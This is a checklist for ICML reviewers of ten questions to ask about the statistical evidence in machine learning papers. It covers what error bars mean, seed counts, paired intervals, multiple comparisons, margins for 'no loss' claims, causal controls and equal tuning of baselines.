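ICML asks reviewers for about three to five key questions, and only those whose answers would probably change their evaluation. Authors can't upload a revised paper during the discussion and have about two weeks to respond, so requests for a new analysis of saved outputs are more realistic than requests for new training. This list is ordered roughly from what a reviewer can check in the table to what might need new runs.

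1. **What does the ± or interval cover?** The caption should name the source of variation and whether the number is a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval. If the ± is no smaller on a benchmark of 10,000 questions than on one of 100, it probably doesn't describe the choice of questions.
2. **How many training runs are behind each cell?** Look for a seed count. Without one, treat every row as a comparison of two particular trained models.
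3. **Does the abstract claim more than the grid samples?** Count pairs of trained models, model families and benchmarks, and ignore the number of rows.
4. **How many independent questions are there?** A benchmark with several questions per passage, or one question at several context lengths, needs a cluster count next to the question count.
5. **Does each gain have its own paired interval?** Separate intervals for the two scores are a poor substitute. The paired interval's half-width times 1.43 is the minimum detectable effect.
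6. **How many comparisons and configurations did the authors try?** A correction or a stated count answers this. Warning signs include a hyperparameter that changes from row to row without a rule, or total compute far above what the printed runs need.
7. **Does "preserved", "comparable" or "no loss" come with a margin?** Look for a number that the authors justified beforehand and an interval that stays inside it.
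8. **Does a claimed trend have its own interval?** "The gain grows with length" needs an estimate of the change in the gain, on a named scale, with the baseline scores printed.
9. **Does the claimed cause have a control?** There should be a row that matches the full method in everything except that cause, and an interval for the difference between those two rows.
10. **Did the baseline get the same tuning?** The paper should describe a search for both variants on validation data. One shared setting for every run, with no search, is a warning sign.
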